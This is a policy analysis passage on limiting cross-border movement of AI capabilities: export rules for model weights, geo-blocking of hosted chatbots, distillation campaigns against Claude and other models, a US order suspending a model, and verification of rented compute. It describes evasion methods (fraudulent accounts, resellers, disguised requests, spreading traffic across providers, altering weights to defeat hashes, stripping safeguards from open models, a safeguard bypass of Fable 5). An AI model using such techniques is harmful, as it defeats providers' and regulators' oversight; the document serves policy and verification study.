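A national filter can still serve as a second defense behind that cap, mostly against an insider with an ordinary connection and no official help. China's filter is poorly suited to this, since the slowdown that Zhu and colleagues measured affected incoming files much more than outgoing ones. A filter also can't stop the state that runs it from stealing another country's weights, because that state will let the file in.

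Weights also leave when a company installs its model on a customer's machines. In January 2024 a model named Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model. If the customer is abroad, the weights have already crossed the border legally, and their security depends on the customer's staff.

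### Licences to export weights

The United States has tried once to license the export of model weights specifically. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less capable than the best open ones, because restricting a model does little when anyone can download a better one. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it, so the attempt did not test whether licensing could keep weights from moving.

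In the summer of 2026, Chinese Ministry of Commerce officials met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also considered using the national security law to punish anyone who leaks or steals a company's AI technology. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered scheme in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside the country.

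The proposal that followed was milder. On 16 October, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry listed 23 AI technologies that they want to add to the catalogue of banned and restricted exports, with comments open until 15 November. Technology already in the public domain, through open release or academic papers, falls outside it. For the rest, the ministry explained in its answers to reporters that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country:

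| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights openly | Covered, with near-automatic approval |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, and may qualify for automatic approval |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Covered; needs a licence |
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |

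Taken literally, this makes it easier to give the weights to the whole world than to one foreign customer. That makes sense if the aim is to see who receives Chinese technology and to keep Chinese models popular abroad, but it makes little sense as a way to stop dangerous weights from spreading. A few items face a complete ban, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, writes in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that the draft would also ban exporting any model, however small, trained on what Chinese law calls core data.

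Accounts of the size threshold conflict. Yuyuan Tantian gives 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 2 trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models as the draft's indicators, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the 2 trillion figure. But Saillofest (2026) writes in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* that the draft leaves the threshold to the final version. None of the three indicators would be easy to apply. A developer can stay under a parameter limit by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and a top-ten rule requires someone to maintain the ranking.

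Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, but they decide for themselves whether a transfer is covered. According to Yuyuan Tantian, two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered and completed both open releases and overseas licensing within a week. The same account assured companies that they can keep selling abroad as usual (Stan 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). So far the scheme has disrupted the industry little, and it has given the ministry a record of each exporter, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, which no foreign government has. If China joined an agreement on advanced models, this register should be among the first documents a verifier asks for, though it would omit transfers that companies decided they did not need to report.

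Yuyuan Tantian overstates the difference when it says that the American framework sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them, while China regulates the act of exporting. The Chinese ministry also favors some countries, promising easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded with other governments in Shanghai in July.

Beijing could do much more if it chose. Webster is certain that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials have not yet found any release too risky. He thinks fear of dissidents using open models is unlikely to trigger a crackdown, because the state already watches its online platforms closely. Fear of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to trigger one. But open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers, and they undercut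 American rivals' prices. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) quotes officials who described most AI technologies as still freely exportable.

### Whether to ban foreign open weights

US policymakers are currently worried about foreign model weights entering the country. On 20 November 2026, the chairs of two House committees published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove, and argue that the models are worse. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes in the foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't reveal where it came from.

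Even so, the chairs do not recommend a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists recommendations to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, require an "AI bill of materials" that records which models a product contains, and build American open-weight alternatives. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress was advancing a bill in September that would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

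One argument for a wider ban is that customers could become dependent on Chinese developers. The chairs argue that these developers sell below cost with state support and can change their terms once customers rely on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separately. The other argument concerns what the models can do. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. Anyone can remove the safeguards from such an open model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

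A ban on possession would do little about the second problem. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A South Korean law against downloading DeepSeek would hardly have deterred someone already committing a much more serious crime, possibly from another country. A ban would do more to reduce dependence, because the firms that would become dependent obey the law. But the Caixin Global article, which uses Singapore as its example, argues that banning Chinese models there would hollow out the economy and still wouldn't keep the models out.

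Procurement rules look like the most enforceable part of the American proposals, because a government can audit its own contractors, but they would not reduce the number of copies of model weights in the world.

Open weights also help anyone designing an agreement, because testers who hold them can find out what a model can do without permission from the developer or its government, and testing costs far less than training. A ban would remove this advantage. Yuyuan Tantian makes this argument in support of China's policy and has an obvious interest in doing so, but the argument is a good one. If Beijing restricted its best models to domestic use, fewer people could misuse them, but foreign governments would know much less about what Chinese companies had built.

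### What each degree of split would change

If the internet is split only by law, model weights can cross the border as easily as before, and only people who fear the law behave differently. That can still be useful, because a large company won't build its products on weights that could get it prosecuted, and an employee may hesitate to copy them. Evidence of a breach would come from audits, court cases and whistleblowers, and very little from network traffic.

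A filtered border like China's makes downloading models slower and less convenient, much more so for individuals than for companies with approved VPNs. Foreign researchers can track some of the models' spread because domestic mirrors are usually public websites, at least until the state blocks foreigners from them.

An allowlisted border would stop ordinary people from reaching foreign repositories. It would also make it harder to smuggle weights out, since an outgoing file would have to go through an approved service. Of the degrees of closure, this one adds the most protection for closely held weights. But every approved service that lets users store or send files is a possible exit, so the state would have to either leave most email and cloud storage off the list or inspect what passes through them. The state's own laboratories would presumably be on the list and could import anything.

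Disconnection blocks ordinary network transfers in both directions, except for people whose lines stay open. During Iran's 88-day shutdown, an approved user with a steady 1 Mbit/s connection could have downloaded 95% of a terabyte. At 10 Mbit/s, a full terabyte would have taken about nine days. People can carry storage drives across all four kinds of border equally easily, and a shutdown gives them a reason to do so.

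### How a leak would show

Outsiders know about past leaks because someone made the weights public. The person who had LLaMA posted it, and Miqu was identified because strangers could download it and compare its answers with another model's. A government that stole a rival's weights would not release them. The owner might find traces in its own logs, such as an unexplained rise in outgoing traffic or unusual access by an employee, but it might find nothing if a careful insider copied the weights to a drive. A long period without visible leaks is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

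Hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes, are useful for checking honest parties. If a company has declared the hashes of the weights it holds, a verifier can compare them with the hash of a file on the company's server without seeing the weights. A thief can defeat this check by altering a single parameter, which leaves the model's behaviour practically unchanged.

Owners can also mark the model's behaviour. During training they teach it to give an odd, specific reply to a secret question, then ask that question of any service they suspect of running a copy. The odd reply would be strong evidence of copying, but a normal answer proves little because further training can remove the mark. The test also requires access to the suspect service, which a thief who keeps the model for internal use behind a closed border won't allow.

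## Stopping people from using AI models hosted abroad

A hosted model is in one way easier to withhold than a file of weights. A smuggler needs to get the file across the border only once, while the user of a hosted model needs a working connection and a valid account whenever they use it. Slowing foreign traffic can make large downloads impractical, but it barely affects chatbots, which use very little bandwidth. At 1 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 93 days to arrive, while a 4-kilobyte answer takes about a thirtieth of a second. To stop people from using a foreign chatbot, a state therefore has to block the service outright.

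### Two gates

Someone in Shanghai may be unable to use a chatbot hosted in California because the provider refuses customers in China or because the Chinese state blocks the provider.

OpenAI has left China, Russia and Iran off its list of supported countries since it launched ChatGPT, according to the archived copies of the list that Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) examined in *Where there's a will there's a way*. At first, new users needed an IP address and a phone number in a permitted country. On 9 July 2024 OpenAI also began blocking traffic from unsupported countries to its API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refuses to serve commercial customers in China or foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Location checks can't enforce the rule on subsidiaries, because a subsidiary in Singapore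 has a Singaporean address, phone number and bank.

A state can block a provider's domain name or press companies to restrict access. In 2023, China told its large technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services to their users. After Italy's data protection authority objected to ChatGPT, OpenAI itself blocked users in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023.

The provider holds the account details, the payment record and the full text of every question and answer. The state can see that a computer contacted the provider, when it did so, and roughly how much data passed, but encryption hides the text. Resellers make both sets of information less reliable. Bao and colleagues report that soon after ChatGPT's launch, a market emerged for ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers, suitable IP addresses and access through relay servers.

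| How someone in an excluded country uses a model | What the provider that refused them sees | What their own government sees |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's hosted model, through a VPN | Account, payment details and full text, with a misleading location | An encrypted connection to a VPN server |
| The provider's hosted model, through a reseller | Text from many people, mixed together under the reseller's accounts | A connection to the reseller, and the reseller's records if it can seize them |
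| A hosted model from another supplier | Nothing | A connection to that supplier |
| Downloaded weights on a local machine | Nothing | Little, unless it tracks the chips |

### What scientists did in 2023

Scientists are a convenient group for measuring leakage because they publish their writing and state where they work. Bao and colleagues studied whether researchers in the countries that OpenAI excluded used ChatGPT less than researchers elsewhere.

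The researchers looked for signs of ChatGPT use in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took 5,000 older abstracts from the biomedical servers bioRxiv and medRxiv and 20,000 from arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing. They had ChatGPT polish each one, then trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. The detector marked an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if the four classifiers gave it an average probability above one half of having been polished.

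The detector correctly classified 97% of abstracts from the biomedical servers and 94% of those from arXiv, none of which it had seen in training. The team also tried a version on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared using AI to write. It flagged nearly all of them, while GPTZero, a commercial detector, missed about three-quarters.

The researchers then ran the detector on about 340,000 preprints from March 2019 to March 2024. They counted a preprint as lacking legal access only if all its authors worked in excluded countries, mostly China. By August 2023 the detector flagged 22.3% of preprints from China and 11.1% of those from countries with legal access. Baidu didn't open Ernie Bot, the first big Chinese chatbot, to the general public until August 31, so lawful Chinese alternatives can't explain much of the difference.

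The gap is smaller in regressions that control for subject and month. Over the whole period, use was higher among authors without legal access, by 7.9 percentage points on the biomedical servers and 2.2 points on arXiv. For the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT had no major public rival, the regressions show no difference on the biomedical servers. On arXiv, authors without access appeared to use ChatGPT 2.1 points less, though this difference was not statistically significant. Most of it probably comes from the detector. Among arXiv preprints from before ChatGPT existed, the detector flagged 4.5% of those from countries with access and 2.8% of those from countries without, a gap of 1.7 points.

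OpenAI's refusal left a great deal of use in place. Whether it reduced use is harder to say, because nobody knows how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT otherwise. Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found no difference in the first ten weeks and 2.2 points more use without access over the whole period. But the comparison assumes that Chinese biologists want help with English about as much as Korean or Japanese ones do. If Chinese universities push harder for papers in English, the refusal could have cut use substantially and still left it above Korea's. The data therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the restriction has "proven ineffective."

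Polishing an abstract is also one of the lightest uses of a chatbot, since it takes one request per paper and a borrowed account is enough. A paid editor abroad could have done it too, and the detector could not distinguish the two cases. The study acknowledges that scientists may be more motivated and better able than other workers to get around a block, and Chinese universities often had legal VPNs. The study is therefore weak evidence about the general public or anyone who needs a foreign model all day.

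Repeating the study now would be difficult because the detector recognises the vocabulary of a model from 2022, and researchers in China can polish their English with lawful domestic chatbots. The sample also ends before OpenAI blocked API traffic.

### When another supplier will serve them

By 2025, people whom American providers refused to serve could use a free chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, without a payment card. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also lists Iran among the places where adoption was strongest, but gives no figure in the text. Adoption stayed low in North America and Europe.

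The estimates rest on telemetry, the usage data that Microsoft's software sends back to the company. To estimate how many people use AI in each country, Microsoft adjusts this data for the market shares of operating systems and devices, internet penetration and population. It does not separately explain how it derived individual products' shares. If Microsoft locates users by IP address, a Russian who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN in Finland is counted as a user in Finland, and the figures understate ChatGPT use in the countries that OpenAI excludes. The Chinese figure is hard to believe, given the popularity of ByteDance's Doubao and other domestic chatbots. Microsoft probably left most of these out of the set of products it measured.

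Microsoft also has an interest in the figures showing a large DeepSeek share, which helps any American company that wants Washington's support abroad. It sells its own assistant, Copilot, holds a large stake in OpenAI, and presents the figures as part of a race between the United States and China to spread their national models. Still, hardly anyone else has usage data from Belarus or Cuba.

The latest edition, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), gives no DeepSeek shares, but it shows that the proportion of people using any AI product grew faster than average in countries that American providers exclude. Since the first half of 2025, it had risen by 24.6% in Russia, 27.6% in Belarus and 31.4% in Iran, against about 18% worldwide. The Iranian figure is doubtful because Iran was cut off for more than half of the first quarter of 2026, including all of March,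 when very little telemetry can have left the country. Most of that estimate must therefore come from Microsoft's adjustments or from data for the few connected weeks.

Together, the preprint study and Microsoft's data suggest that many people in countries refused access to ChatGPT found a way to use it in early 2023, when they had no comparable chatbot. Once DeepSeek was available as a free substitute, many seem to have chosen that instead. The evidence for switching is circumstantial because neither source follows the same people over time, and people also have other reasons to choose DeepSeek. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek usage is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and attributes this to its price and to Chinese companies' partnerships there, including Huawei's.

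If the aim is to keep a capability from a third country, users switching to another supplier may be worse than users getting around the block. A Russian who reaches ChatGPT through a reseller still leaves a trace, however muddled, in OpenAI's logs, while one who uses DeepSeek leaves it in China. Refusing service also achieves little unless the model is clearly better than what others offer, or the other suppliers refuse the same customers. An agreement to withhold hosted models from a country would have to include every capable supplier, which today means at least the American and Chinese ones.

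### Copying a model through its answers

A foreign developer may also use a hosted model for *distillation*, which means training a new model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's hosted model takes a great many requests, all of which pass through the competitor's servers.

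According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers ran more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Many of the requests were for coding or using software tools. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such reasoning makes good training material.

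Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A single prompt in these campaigns could look harmless, and Anthropic recognised the pattern only because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

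In September Anthropic reported larger numbers, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to a wire report in ThePrint. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged around 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds. The same report describes an allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. If so, some people who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot were sending their questions, some of them sensitive, to an American company that does not serve China.

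The US government has backed the general charge. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and says they extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the companies got round geographic limits through resellers known as "transfer stations". To avoid detection, they sent requests through services that automatically disguise details about the user. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They also spread requests over several providers so that no single company saw the whole operation.

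It is much clearer that the copying happened than how much it helped. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends on it "in significant part". But Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips, and only it can check its logs. The number of exchanges is also inconclusive. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they came to about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. But a model can learn far more per token from a stronger model's worked solutions than from ordinary web pages. Measuring the effect would require comparing models trained with and without the copied outputs, which only the accused companies could do.

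Anthropic could count these exchanges because they took place on its own servers. A developer that downloads open weights can collect as many outputs as its own chips will produce without anyone else knowing. The provider also can't see what the copier does after a distillation campaign ends. If the copier releases its new model as open weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have done with theirs, the copied abilities become available to people the original provider can't monitor or refuse.

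Detecting the traffic was not enough to stop it. One reseller network in Anthropic's February findings ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. If a provider had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak, not far above the number that network already ran. The limit would also have frustrated ordinary programmers whose coding agents make hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case reached a model in the company's strongest class.

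### The June 2026 order to cut off foreigners

The US government tried a much blunter form of refusal in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not affect the company's other models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

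The order did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. The US law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm points out that checking logins would not have been enough. If an American company builds a model into a sales tool that its staff abroad use, requests from foreigners reach the model under the American company's account.

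The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic later tested weaker models and reports that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit code. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese company.

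On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), but kept Fable 5 restricted. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that also refuses more harmless requests. None of this solved the problem of telling foreigners from Americans. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it remained unclear what had changed to address the Commerce Department's concern about foreign nationals. At the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of approved customers, which avoids the problem by admitting only people the provider has vetted.

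A provider can evidently withdraw a hosted model worldwide within about a day, which no government can do with released weights. Withdrawing a hosted model from only one group of people is far harder.

### Writing a limit that providers can enforce

The June order relied on nationality, which the provider does not record. A workable rule would either use information that providers have, such as the apparent location of a connection, the country of the payment card and the behaviour of the account, or require identity checks for the strongest models. Identity checks would deter casual users and make accounts harder to replace, but they would not stop an approved customer from secretly passing on other people's requests.

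To check whether a provider is refusing users in an excluded country, a verifier has to see the provider's logs, which may not be kept for long. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. An inspector who arrives in the third month would find only what the company chose to preserve, so an agreement should set its own retention period. It should also let providers share information, since someone trying to copy a model who spreads requests over four providers may look like an ordinary customer to each.

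The verifier can test for leaks without logs by repeatedly trying to buy access from inside the excluded country and recording the price and how long each account lasts. Rising prices and short-lived accounts would suggest that the refusal to serve that country works. However, the testers may be breaking local law and would need protection.

How much the users' own state can add depends on how far it has closed its network. In a legal split, it can only forbid domestic companies to resell the foreign service. At a filtered border, it can block the provider's domain, but determined users will buy a VPN. An allowlisted border cuts ordinary people off from foreign chatbots unless an approved site relays their requests. Disconnection stops access to foreign-hosted models at once. But a state that closes its border usually exempts some users, as Iran did, and its own AI laboratories are likely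 to be among them. The three US agencies think Beijing was probably aware of the distillation campaigns. Other parties that want to cut off a laboratory that has its government's approval can rely only on the provider to refuse service.

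## Controlling and monitoring rented compute across borders

A laboratory that cannot buy enough advanced chips at home can rent them in another country and use them remotely. The chips never cross the laboratory's own border, so customs records don't capture the rental. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 its rules did not clearly cover a Chinese company that used the same chips in Malaysia. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the US think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips this way. That would increase its compute by about 60%, which implies that it otherwise has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. Rental contracts are private, so the estimate depends on the accuracy of those reports. But even a tenth of that number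 would far exceed the thousand or so chips that can complete a 10<sup>25</sup>-operation run within a year.

Rented compute, unlike a state's own data centre, gives a verifier a third party to work with. The company that owns the chips keeps records for its own purposes and is often subject to a different government from its tenant's.

### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

The most detailed public account of such a rental is a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips in total. The engineers' employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone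 had broken the law. The figures come from the newspaper's sources, but they are plausible, since each of the 60 drives would have held about 1.3 terabytes.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents inspected it alongside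 Singapore's police. By November 2026 Megaspeed was on a US blacklist, about two years after the investigation began, whereas a large training run takes a few months.

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that some of the projects depend on Chinese demand. Malaysia therefore has a reason not to scrutinise tenants too closely, but it also has a reason to keep Washington content, because the chips are American. In November its trade minister told operators to comply with the new US rules, and the government advised them not to host or serve seven blacklisted companies, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises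 data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The advice names only those seven companies, so a tenant can get around it by registering a new one.

### What the owner of the chips can see

A cloud provider knows who signed the contract, who paid, how many chips it assigned, in which building and for how many hours. It can measure how much electricity the servers draw and how much data enters and leaves, and it can see the IP addresses at the other end of each connection.

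A cloud provider usually can't see what a tenant is computing. A tenant that rents bare machines installs its own software and can encrypt its disks, and recent Nvidia chips can also keep data encrypted in memory. Providers learn more when they sell a managed service, in which their own software runs the customer's training job, because that software requires the size of the model and the time left in the job.

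Network traffic gives a clue to the kind of work a site is doing. Training at a single site moves enormous amounts of data between chips but very little in or out of the building, while a site that answers customers' questions sends a steady stream of text to many addresses. A tenant could disguise one kind of work by imitating the traffic of the other. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it is likely to be difficult to tell workloads apart by outside measurements such as power use when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise them.

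### Checking who the customer is

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a stricter version, for chip exporters, of the "know your customer" checks that banks have long had to do. A cloud provider could apply the same steps to its customers.

The provider first collects the customer's legal name, registration number, address, parent companies, ultimate owners, directors and intended use of the chips. It then screens the names against US lists of restricted companies and people. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links, but it misses any that its database lacks. The provider then files a signed form with the regulator, stating that it found no warning signs or explaining how it resolved them. Later, an accredited auditor checks that the provider did all this, although the United States has not yet set up a system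 for accrediting such auditors. The regulator also compares the forms with its licence and shipment records to find large customers for whom nobody filed a form.

The Malaysian case shows how a customer could get past these checks. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its suppliers began asking more questions, it set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors, reportedly at the data centre's request. Screening the new company's name against a list would presumably have found nothing. Tracing its money or asking why engineers kept arriving from Beijing might have revealed the connection. But a provider that helps its customer look local won't make these checks, so somebody else has to repeat at least some of them.

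Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips would stand out. They rate the effectiveness of this check as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business justifies the order.

### Adding up what each customer used

An audit of provisioned compute counts the compute a customer received, regardless of what the customer says. The version that Avellar and Grunewald propose has four steps.

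1. The provider gathers its records of which chips it assigned to each customer and for how long, along with the bills and any measurements of use or power draw.
2. It converts the chips and hours of each job into operations, which requires a figure for the share of peak speed achieved.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to the regulator or an auditor.

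If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, the usual number, and ran for 90 days at 40% of their peak, they would perform about 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (2,400 chips × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds). That is below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU's AI Act. At 60% of peak, they would perform 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above it. A provider that cannot measure utilization has to assume a figure, so for a run of this size its assumption determines whether the customer appears to have crossed the threshold. An agreement could avoid this dispute by limiting chip-hours, which a provider can count.

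Reports twice a year are also too slow, because a 90-day run could start just after one report and finish three months before the next. It would be better for the provider to notify the verifier as soon as a customer used, say, a quarter of the limit.

Like the companies that distilled American models, a tenant can spread its use over several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. This is difficult even within one country. If the providers are in countries that restrict which business records can be sent abroad, each may hold evidence that it cannot lawfully share.

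Underreporting would be easiest to detect by comparing the number of chips shipped to a site with the number the provider reports as billed to customers, idle or in its own use. A provider that has 20,000 chips and bills customers for 12,000 needs to account for the other 8,000.

### US rules on renting

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreigner who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty in January 2025, and it did not issue one later that year. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out chips it owned.

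In May 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued guidance on training AI models for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS warned that Americans may need a licence to support such training if they know it will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance depends on what the provider knows about the model's purpose, which is the hardest thing for a provider to see.

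The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power over rented compute. BIS has held in several opinions since 2009 that cloud services fall outside its authority. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. As of mid-November, the Senate had not passed it.

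The Senate's text would let the department require a licence if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, an example from the office of one of its sponsors (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). IAPS notes that this text covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, so a company could train the same model on a managed service instead. The House text seems broad enough to cover software used over the network, including chatbots. If so, it would give a stronger legal basis to orders like the one in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models.

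The Bureau of Industry and Security has acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and regulates the chips rather than their rental. Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

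"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak, they would take a little over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Keeping every data centre under the threshold would mean spreading the reported 670,000 chips across nearly 900 sites. The rule leaves room for a laboratory to run one modest project slowly, but not for Chinese companies to keep renting at their present volume.

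BIS also requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, so part of the 2024 identity proposal now applies through the chip supply chain. It requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption from the licence requirement for companies with US headquarters that file monthly reports. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

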